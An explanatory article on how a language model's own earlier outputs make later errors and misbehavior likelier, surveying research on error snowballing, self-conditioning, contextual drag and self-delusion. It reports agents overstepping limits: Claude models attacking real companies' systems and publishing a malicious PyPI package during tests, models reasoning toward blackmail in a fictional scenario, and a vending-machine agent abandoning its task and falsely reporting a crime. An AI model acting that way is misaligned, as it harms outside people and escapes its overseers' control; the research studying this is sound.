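# Misbehavior driven by a language model's own earlier outputs

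## How a model's output becomes its input

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes by adding one small piece at a time. Before adding each piece, it processes all the text so far, including its own. Misbehavior driven by a model's own earlier outputs occurs when something in those outputs, such as a mistake, a role the model has been playing, or reasoning that excuses a bad act, makes the next piece more likely to be wrong or harmful. Researchers have found this pattern in simple arithmetic, in long conversations that reinforced a user's delusions, and in AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) that kept attacking real companies' computers despite signs that the targets were real.

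### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and typically has about 100,000 to choose from, according to *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026). Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn any input text into a probability for each possible next token. After training, the weights stay fixed. The software that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities (or takes the most probable one), appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the standard scheme, which *AdaSD* (2025) describes, the cycle ends when the model produces a special stop token.

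All the text that the model receives at one step is its context. Write $x_1, \dots, x_{t_0}$ for the tokens that are there before the model starts, and $x_{t_0+1}, \dots, x_L$ for the ones it adds. The chain rule of probability, which *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) applies to a whole text, then gives the probability of the model's output:

$$P_\theta(x_{t_0+1}, \dots, x_L \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t_0}) = \prod_{t=t_0+1}^{L} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

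The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, which are the same in every factor. Each factor is the probability of one token given every token before it. The text to the right of the bar grows from one factor to the next by the token the model has just written.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the state or territory it is in. The probabilities in this example are invented, and each word counts as one token.

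1. The context holds only the question. The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, and the draw happens to land on "Sydney".
2. The context is now the question plus "Sydney". A comma has a probability of 0.9, and the software draws it.
3. The context is the question, "Sydney" and the comma. "NSW", for New South Wales, has a probability of 0.9. After "Canberra" it would have had perhaps 0.01.

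The whole answer had a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.08. Its last token is correct about Sydney but wrong about the capital, so one unlucky draw produced two false statements. Always choosing the most probable token would have avoided this draw, but the third step would still depend on the first. The model cannot delete "Sydney" and can only write a correction after it, which models often do.

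This left-to-right design dominates current generative AI, according to *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Diffusion models, the alternative, revise many positions of a text in parallel. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so if it behaves well in the first message and badly in the five-hundredth, the difference comes only from its context and random sampling.

### What a context holds

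In a chatbot or an agent the context is a patchwork by several hands.

| Part | What it contains | Whose text it is |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions | The developer's |
| User turns | Questions, requests, pasted documents | The user's |
| Model turns | Replies, and commands to software tools | Self-generated |
| Reasoning | Working that the model writes before a reply or action | Self-generated |
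| Tool results | Search results, web pages, program output | Mixed: outside text that the model's action often caused |
| Summaries | A short version of earlier text | Mixed: usually the model's wording of everybody's material |

Strictly, self-generated context is only the text that the same model wrote earlier in the same conversation or task. The model also influences text that comes partly from other sources. When it runs a faulty program, the computer produces the error message, but only because the model ran the program. When it summarizes a user's words, it rephrases them and can present the user's guess as a fact.

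In a long task, the context also holds only part of the trajectory, which is researchers' term for the full sequence of a model's reasoning, actions and results. Developers can clear old tool results and reasoning before the text reaches the model, as Anthropic's *Context editing* describes for the company's Claude models. They can also use compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary of the older turns, and the developer may keep the most recent turns word for word. In the version described in OpenAI's developer documentation, compaction produces an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in a form not meant for human readers, so nobody outside the company can check what the item has kept.

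Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, can apparently reinforce or weaken a position the model took earlier. In its 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic examined a long run in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside systems during a test. Investigators paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect the real world. The share of answers acknowledging the possibility fell to near zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second.

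### Mistakes, harmful acts and false beliefs

Three different things can go wrong in a model's earlier text, and they call for different measurements.

A mistake is output that fails at the task. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who received code for one way of mapping data and then asked for another method. The model carried a setting over from the old code into the new code, where it was a bug. An answer key or a test run catches such errors.

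A model can cause harm without making a technical mistake. In the incident that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package worked, and 15 outside machines installed it. A score for task success could count such an act as progress, so judging it requires looking at its effects on other people.

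A model can also state a false belief and build on it. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and it planned accordingly. "Belief" here means a claim that the model writes down and uses as a premise. It is much harder to establish whether anything inside the model corresponds to that claim. Anthropic first reported that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on the model's own statements.

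These often occur together, but not always. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company. It attacked anyway because it assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise, so convincing it that the internet was real would not have prevented the attack.

### Restarting a model and writing in its name

When a model goes wrong late in a long task, the cause may be its own earlier text, but it may also be the task becoming harder, the length of the context, or pressure from the user. Researchers separate these causes by changing the context and running the model again.

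The basic technique is resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded trajectory, often after an edit, to see what it does. Because the model's next tokens are drawn at random, a single restart is weak evidence of how it tends to behave. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning in which models decided to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario and restarted it 100 times for each sentence. They could then compare the distribution of outcomes with and without each sentence.

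Prefill is text that somebody places in the context as if the model had written it. Chat systems label each turn as the user's or the model's, and a prefill goes in the model's turn. In the simplest form, described in Anthropic's developer guide, the developer writes the opening of Claude's reply and Claude continues from there. Claude models from version 4.6 onward no longer accept this from developers, according to Agno's software documentation page *Anthropic Append Trailing User Message*. A company can still do it with its own models.

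Anthropic did so with an unreleased research model that had broken into outside companies' systems and then stopped when it recognized a real company's name. When restarted from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs. It backed off every time when a prefill in its reasoning stated that the situation was real, and never when the prefill stated that the internet was simulated. With a neutral prefill, it backed off in 14% of runs, which is a fairer baseline than 5.5% because inserting any text may disturb the run a little.

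### Remove it, replace it, or ask a fresh copy

The most direct test is to remove the model's earlier replies. Huang and colleagues kept the user's messages and replaced each assistant reply with a short placeholder. On school mathematics problems whose details arrive over several messages, this partly restored accuracy. In some of the recovered cases, the model with the full context had invented a detail early on and relied on it to the end. In everyday conversations, removing the replies slightly lowered quality, as expected when a user asks for changes to something the model wrote. But the replies in the main everyday test came from stored chat logs, not from the tested model. In a further experiment with each model's own replies, omitting them often worked about as well as keeping them.

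Removing a sentence from a chain of reasoning is harder, because the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. A plain deletion would not distinguish a sentence that does not matter from one whose idea the model wrote again. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the sentence's content no longer came back, and counted the attempts this took. To measure the sentence's effect, they compared outcomes with the sentence to outcomes from restarts in which nothing similar reappeared. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

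Removing earlier replies also shortens the context, and models tend to do worse on long contexts whatever they contain. Replacing the replies instead controls for length. Huang and colleagues had flagged 104 of 729 responses by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as carrying over something unwanted from earlier replies. They took the 96 that fell into the three most common categories, replaced every earlier reply with unrelated encyclopedia text or program code of the same length, and generated the responses again. The carryover disappeared in all 96, so length alone does not explain it. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can hardly repeat a false fact from a passage that does not contain it, and generating the responses again might have cleared some of them even with the original history. In one run GPT-5.2 treated the filler as its own writing and apologized for it, saying that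 "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a more tightly controlled test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running sum over many turns, and rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share, starting at zero, was wrong. The format and number of turns stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy at turn 100 had to come from the errors. Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose.

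The effect of replacement text can depend on where it comes from. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail reasoning. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another run, had little effect on the final decision, and the models often ignored them or soon moved on from them. Sentences that the same model had produced at that point, which the researchers selected from many restarts, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A null result from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the model's own text was harmless. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute placed their edits where they would be less jarring. They let Mythos 5 compact its record, added facts to the summary as if the model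 had come across them earlier, and resumed the task.

Macar and colleagues also tested the effect of a model's text apart from the prompt that produced it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, selected reasoning that never mentioned the hint, and copied increasingly long portions of it into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, so the hint still influenced the model through its own earlier reasoning. Usually, no single sentence was responsible. The team had picked questions on which the hint worked, so the size of the effect is not typical.

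A fresh copy is a new run of the same model without the earlier history. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly said the system was real for about 1% of its actions. This gap overstates the effect, because the fresh copies were asked directly, while the original run often did not address the question. The comparison for the unreleased research model is better because it covers a stretch in which that model was actively debating whether the system was real. The figures were 66% for fresh copies and 31% for the run. However, those fresh copies had seen neither the model's own reasoning nor the task instructions, which wrongly stated that there was no internet access, so the instructions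 may explain some of the difference.

### Agent or environment

A model could refuse to harm anyone when it receives a request with no earlier context, but do that harm a thousand actions into a task because of what it has written along the way. The weights are identical in both cases, which raises the question of whether the model's earlier text is part of the agent or part of the environment the agent is responding to. One could say that the agent is sound and its environment is bad, since the context is input and the model would have responded in the same way if a stranger had typed every word of it. One could also count the text as part of the agent, because the model's own weights produced its plans and excuses, and people usually consider a train of thought part of the person who has it.

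## Errors that make further errors likelier

A language model that has made one mistake is often more likely to make another. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a 2023 paper by Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues, examined this effect with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The paper tested OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions such as whether a certain number is prime. The models tended to answer yes or no first and explain afterward, and after a wrong "no" they made up factors to support it. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. So the models could usually tell that the claims were false, but still made them after giving a wrong answer.

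Snowballing of this kind happens within a single reply, when the model makes a second false claim to justify the first. Researchers have since asked whether mistakes in a long task also raise the error rate of later steps in which the model isn't justifying an earlier mistake.

### Steady and rising error rates

Errors accumulate in any long task, even if every step is equally reliable. Suppose an agent copies 100 invoices into a spreadsheet and has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. On average it makes one error, and its chance of making none is about 37% (0.99^100).

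Now suppose that the error rate rises to 5% after the first error and stays there. The agent reaches invoice $t$ with a clean record with probability $0.99^{t-1}$, so the expected number of errors is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left[0.99^{t-1}\cdot 0.01+\left(1-0.99^{t-1}\right)\cdot 0.05\right]\approx 2.5$$

The chance of a flawless run is still 37%, because the error rate does not change until after the first error. All the extra errors fall in runs that already contain one. Those runs now average 3.9 errors, compared with 1.6 at the steady rate. Self-conditioning, the rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors, should produce this pattern.

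Counting errors in finished runs cannot establish whether earlier errors cause later ones, because a batch of invoices that is hard to read would also produce several errors together. To test for causation, an experimenter has to change the earlier errors and keep everything else the same.

### The running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed their very simple running-sum task to measure execution, the ability to carry out a plan, separately from the ability to make one. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user gives a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total, without writing any reasoning. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, and the sequence of words is the plan.

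The team first tested Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the smallest in each family got the first step right every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when they did only one of these. They made mistakes because they had to do both while keeping a running total.

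If each step succeeds with a fixed probability $p$, and a single error ruins the task, then the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$ has about

$$H_s(p)=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% the figure is 693. Small gains in reliability per step can therefore bring very large gains in the length of task a model can finish, which is why the team called diminishing returns an illusion.

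The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, but it fell steadily over the turns. The team measured it by checking whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, so the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. If the model wrongly reports 67 after "coach" and then 3 after "doubt", the last answer counts as correct, because 67 − 64 = 3. Since old errors are not counted again, the falling score means that the model was making new errors more often.

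The length of the history alone explains part of the decline. Even with every earlier answer made correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start. Planting errors in a history of the same length lowered accuracy further, so the errors had an effect separate from length.

The drop in score is unlikely to come from the model correcting its earlier errors. A model that replaced a wrong total with the true one would lose a point, because its answer would not follow from the previous total. But finding the true total would have required the model to add many numbers at once, and without written reasoning even much larger models could not reliably add two new numbers in a single turn.

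Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but errors in their history still made them less accurate. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but lost accuracy as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Sinha and colleagues conclude in the text that size does not reduce self-conditioning, but write in a figure caption that size increases it. The first claim is safer, since a model that starts near 100% has more accuracy to lose.

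### What thinking changed

All these models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Thinking models reason in writing before they answer, and developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs. When the team switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

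In the abstract of an early version, the team wrote that recent thinking models "do not self-condition", but in a later version's abstract they wrote only that thinking "mitigates" the effect. The later wording fits the evidence better, because the team ran this test only on the Qwen3 family and it is unclear why those models succeeded. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer more than a likely continuation of the text. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each turn afresh, and this may be what protected them instead.

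Gemma 3 provides some evidence for the role of deletion. The team instructed the Gemma models to think step by step, but after a history of bare answers they still gave bare answers. When the team instead filled the history with worked reasoning that contained errors, accuracy fell as the errors increased. Gemma 3 was also trained differently from Qwen3, so this does not settle the question, but it suggests caution about agents that keep their old reasoning in context.

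Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle two words at once, while R1, DeepSeek's thinking model, handled about 200. The best model at the time, GPT-5, handled more than 1,000.

### A wrong draft in front of a reasoning model

The running sum is easy for a thinking model, which needs only the latest total from its old answers. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on harder problems, each presented with a failed attempt. The models were told to check the attempt step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write their own solution. Their solutions were biased toward similar errors, an effect the paper calls "contextual drag".

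They tested 11 models on eight tasks, which included competition mathematics, science questions, code and a number puzzle. The three proprietary models took only the four mathematics sets. The team kept problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, since these are the ones where a second attempt is most useful. On 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, with 16 attempts at each, the percentages of correct answers included these:

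| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics sets, and many lost more on the other tasks. GPT-5 lost about 6 points here and on one other set, and almost nothing on the remaining two. Each set has 10 to 21 problems, so small differences between the strongest models mean little, but the weaker models had large losses on all eight tasks.

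The prompt with a draft is longer and includes an extra task, which could itself reduce accuracy. Results from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, are better evidence that the draft's content matters. Each solution can be written as a tree, so the team could count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it. This remained true when the team removed a line of the prompt that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas from the draft.

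Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not always help. On the 2024 AIME problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 66% with no draft, 44% with a wrong draft and 25% when the prompt stated repeatedly that the draft was wrong. The warning raised Nemotron-32B's score from 68% to 77%, still below the 84% it scored without a draft. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, five of the six models given the warning did better than with no draft. A likely reason is that the warning ruled out one option.

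The team also looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron-32B then scored 93% on the 2024 problems, higher than its score without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 29%, against 52% without a draft, even though this selection favors attempts that were already going well.

### Repeating a mistake or making a new one

The correct answer in the running sum changes every turn, so repeating a particular wrong answer cannot alone explain a model's poor performance. Other experiments mostly measure such repetition.

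In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) use the title word for cases where the context confines a model to a narrow set of answers. In their main test of the model's own past turns, the user asks the same question several times, and the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time without the user objecting. The team recorded the model's next answer. Across six multiple-choice tests, three small open models lost 10% to 42% of their performance after one wrong answer and 24% to 62% after five.

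Much of this was copying. Seven open models answered graduate-level science questions with four options each, and after ten repetitions, between 75% and 99% of their wrong answers were the planted one. A model picking a wrong option at random would have matched it a third of the time. A model's accuracy on a question without the planted answer was also a poor guide to whether it would get that question wrong when the planted answer was present, so knowing the answer gave little protection.

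Models also copy correct outputs. When Nam and colleagues put a correct program in the history five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts for three of the five coding problems. Without the example, it had written 13, 3 and 27 different programs for those problems. Five identical exchanges in a row look more like a pattern to complete than a conversation, so the experiment probably overstates how strongly a single error affects ordinary use.

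Huang and colleagues searched real conversations for what they call context pollution, in which errors, invented facts or habits of style from earlier replies spread into later ones. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, they flagged 104 GPT-5.2 responses, which came from 39% of the conversations. The most common kind was "intent override", in which a model follows its earlier reply instead of the user's new instruction. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on some code, and it wrote another version of it. These counts are rough, since the researchers checked only some of the flagged cases by hand and the judge's average confidence was about 0.75.

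What would help depends on whether the model is repeating an earlier error or making new ones. If it copies a false fact, removing that fact should be enough. If any earlier errors make it less accurate, as in the running sum, then correcting one answer leaves the others in place, and they still lower its accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this happens because models are trained to predict text that fits its context, and another mistake fits better after a history full of mistakes.

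### Whose errors were they?

Self-conditioning is supposed to be about a model's own errors, but most of these experiments used something else.

| Experiment | Who produced the errors | How the model saw them |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, running sum | The researchers, at a chosen rate | As its own earlier answers |
| Cheng and colleagues, main test | Three strong open models, sometimes including the one tested | As a draft in the request |
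| Cheng and colleagues, repeated revision | The tested model | As a draft in the request |
| Nam and colleagues, mathematics and code | Usually the tested model, whose most common mistake the team reused | As its own earlier answer or the user's suggestion |
| Nam and colleagues, multiple choice | Random choice among the wrong options | As its own earlier answer or the user's suggestion |
| Huang and colleagues, pollution count | GPT-4 models, in stored chats | As its own earlier replies |
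| Huang and colleagues, school mathematics | The tested model | As its own earlier replies |

Errors can affect a model even if it didn't write them. GPT-OSS-20B wrote none of the drafts in the main test by Cheng and colleagues, yet it had some of the largest losses. In the multiple-choice tests, random wrong options also made further errors more likely, even though a model might never have chosen those options itself.

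It is less clear whether it matters that the model sees the error as its own. Nam and colleagues compared errors in the assistant's turns with errors suggested by the user. On coding problems that each model had already failed once, five wrong solutions from the assistant reduced accuracy by 36% on average and one wrong suggestion from the user reduced it by 45%, though the comparison is uneven because the number of errors differed. In mathematics, the reductions were 37% and 39%. On controversial questions, models abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it came from the user. The results show that a model's supposed past statements can influence it about as much as a user can, and sometimes more.

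Fewer experiments have used text that the model itself wrote, but their results are similar. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own latest solution, and its accuracy gradually declined. When they instead took the most common answer among independent attempts, accuracy rose with the number of attempts. The school mathematics test by Huang and colleagues also used each model's own earlier answers, and removing those answers recovered part of the lost accuracy.

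In everyday conversations, the quality of the earlier replies seems to matter more than which model wrote them. Two of the weaker models that Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-20B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, did better without their own earlier replies. When the conversations instead contained stored replies from stronger commercial models, removing those replies no longer helped.

There is no direct comparison between the effects of a model's own errors and those of equally frequent, equally serious errors from another source. Nam and colleagues expect a model's own errors to have the stronger effect, because it is already inclined to make them, but did not test this. The blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues offer some support, since sentences the model had written itself changed its decisions far more than sentences from elsewhere. If the same holds for errors, experiments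 with planted errors understate the problem.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

In real work, an agent can also act on its own wrong answer. An early example comes from *Vending-Bench*, a test that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025. The agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over many days. It orders stock by email, fills the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day.

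In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misread the rules, concluding that the business would fail after ten days without sales. The actual condition was ten days without paying the daily fee. It looked for a support team that did not exist, then decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. The fee continued. Having already written that the business was closed, the model treated the charge as theft and tried to report a financial cybercrime to the FBI.

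Each step made some sense given the one before it, and checking the delivery would have corrected the first mistake. By the end, the model had abandoned its job and accused someone of a crime that had not happened, though only in the simulation. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context filled up, so a simple lack of memory does not explain them. But this was a single run of a long-outdated model, and nobody restarted it with the mistake about the delivery corrected to see whether the rest would still happen.

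Sinha and colleagues estimated how often agents fail in a similar way. They read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent tests and looked for cases where the agent kept building on or repeating its earlier mistakes. They judged that this described about 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures depend on how Sinha and colleagues interpreted the notes. An agent may repeat a failed action because its history influences it, or because it can't find an alternative.

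### Repairs

The simplest fix is to remove older text from the model's context. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 only its most recent turns, and it stayed accurate for longer when they included fewer turns. This works because the task requires only the latest total from the history. An agent that needs a record of what it tried on the first day cannot discard its history so freely.

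Earlier replies can also be summarized instead of removed. Huang and colleagues replaced each one with a one-sentence summary by the same model, and a judge model often rated the resulting answers as good as or better than answers based on the full replies. The new answers were also about a quarter shorter, because the models went over less old material. They then trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the earlier replies. It used 87% as many tokens as keeping everything and preserved more than 99% of the quality, but it did not improve the answers. Another option is to split a conversation into separate branches when the user explores an alternative. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that, in 30 deliberately polluted scenarios, branching reduced context by 58.1% but improved response quality by only 2.5%.

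Asking the model to check its own work has worked less well. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total at every turn, Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks filled its context and its accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the checks.

Cheng and colleagues had models rewrite or filter a wrong draft before using it. Rewriting gave mixed results. On the science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 58% without a draft, 34% with a wrong one and 27% after rewriting it. Filtering worked better. The model first sketched a strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's correct and useful steps, which brought Qwen3-32B back to 58%. Part of the benefit may come from the sketch, which is a partial new attempt at the question. Both methods at least double the computation,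 and neither always restored the accuracy models had without a draft.

Training can make a model depend less on its context. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which it found an error in a draft and then solved the problem from scratch. With a wrong draft, its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached with no draft. On the 2025 problems, it gained only 2 points. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts, which is a serious drawback for an agent whose earlier work is mostly correct.

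Nam and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on questions with errors planted in the conversation history. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy with wrong assistant answers in context was 43% higher than after the same training without planted errors. The gains varied widely by model and task. On tests of logical reasoning, the small model Gemma-2-2B improved from 22% to 46%, while Qwen3-4B stayed at about 58%. On social reasoning, Qwen3-4B improved from 46% to 65%.

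These gains did not reliably carry over when a model retried a problem it had gotten wrong. The training teaches a model to do as well with a misleading history as with none. If the model failed the first time because it could not solve the problem, ignoring that failure leaves it just as likely to fail again.

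## Why a text predictor takes its own words as evidence

People usually write about things they know. Someone who types "they serve burgers here" has probably seen the menu, so a model trained to predict human text learns to treat such sentences as evidence. When the model writes the sentence itself, nobody has checked the menu, but the sentence looks the same in its context. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model trained this way will take its own guesses as evidence about the world, an error called self-delusion. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again.

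### Observation and intervention

Suppose a restaurant serves either burgers or tacos, each with probability 0.5. The model learned from people who had read the menu, and who say "burgers" with probability 0.9 if the restaurant serves burgers and 0.1 if it serves tacos. The model has no access to the menu, so it gives "burgers" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and it samples "burgers". How probable should it now be that the restaurant serves burgers?

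The answer depends on where the word came from. An observation is something that reaches the model from outside, such as a sentence by a person who has read the menu. An intervention is something the model sets itself, without knowing the hidden fact. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the model's statement and $o$ for whatever arrives from outside afterward. If the model treats its statement as an observation, it updates by ordinary conditioning:

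$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible values of $\theta$ gives the probability itself. If the model treats the statement as an intervention, written $do(a)$, one factor drops out:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability that an informed speaker would have made the statement. The second formula omits it because the model generated the statement without knowing $\theta$. Before any outside evidence arrives, ordinary conditioning raises the probability of burgers to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, although the correct value is still 0.5.

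| What the context contains | Probability of burgers by ordinary conditioning | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model's "burgers" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The model's "burgers", twice | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| The model's "burgers", then "tacos" from an informed customer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The model's "burgers" twice, then "tacos" from an informed customer | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The error carries over into what the model writes next. If it imitates a second informed speaker, the chance that this speaker agrees with the first is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, when it should be 0.5. A customer's correction only cancels the model's first guess, and two matching guesses outweigh it.

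The post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* describes the same behavior in terms of imitation. A model that imitates a better-informed person in effect guesses the missing fact and then acts as though it had observed it. It would talk like someone who had read a burger menu in half of all conversations, and like someone who had read a taco menu in the other half.

A larger model or more text of the same kind would not fix this mistake, because the model's predictions about its training text are already correct. The mistake comes from using those predictions to act, and it arises only when the fact was settled before the model stated it. If the model were the cook and its announcement decided the menu, its having said "burgers" would be excellent evidence that burgers were on the menu. Likewise, an agent that names a file can rely on its own record of the name.

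### When a loss looks like support

Ortega and colleagues simulated the effect with five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A program imitated this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When it treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best, two of three runs settled on a wrong machine. One of those runs picked the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the program treated its choices as interventions instead, all three runs picked the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

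Three runs prove little on their own, but the arithmetic explains their results. Under ordinary conditioning, picking a machine multiplies its odds of being the best, relative to any other machine, by six (0.6 / 0.1). Losing on it divides those odds by three (0.75 / 0.25). Picking a machine and losing therefore doubles the odds in its favor.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, came close to testing this in real language models. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, measured its confidence from its token probabilities, and then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx", and either included or omitted advice presented as coming from another model. Seeing the first answer gave Gemma no new information, since that answer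 came from its own probabilities.

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple copying does not explain this, because when researchers replaced the first answer to a trivial question with a wrong one, Gemma usually changed it. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

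The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model. The menu argument does not predict this, because in it the model gives its own statement exactly as much weight as anyone else's. The post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* suggests a reason for the extra weight. Chat training pushes a model to write like an expert on whatever the user asks about, and experts rarely say that their last sentence was wrong. In the menu example, this would mean raising the speaker's reliability. With a reliability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, a single guess would raise the probability of burgers to 0.99.

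### From facts to character

The hidden fact can also be about the writer. Training text comes from people who differ in how careful and honest they are, and a good predictor uses the first lines of a document to infer what kind of person wrote it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to models that have learned from many agents. Such a model treats an action as evidence about which agent is acting, and therefore about what that agent will do later. This inference can mislead the model when it produced the action itself.

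The problem appears in a game where a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model that imitates those winners will usually start with a heart too. It plays as if a less competent player would make the remaining choices, even though it would have followed a first diamond with two more and won.

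A wrong answer can have a similar effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of writers are careful and get 2% of answers wrong, while 5% are careless and get half wrong. Before any answer, the chance of an error is 4.4%. After one error, the writer has a 57% chance of being careless, and the chance of another error is 29%. After two errors in a row, the chance of a third is 49%. The later errors don't have to be related to the first, so this could explain self-conditioning on tasks where the correct answer changes every turn.

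If a language model guesses wrong about the writer of the text so far, the guess can come true, because the model is the writer and produces its next answer to match. This can't happen with a guess about something outside the text, such as what is on a menu, because the guess doesn't change the menu.

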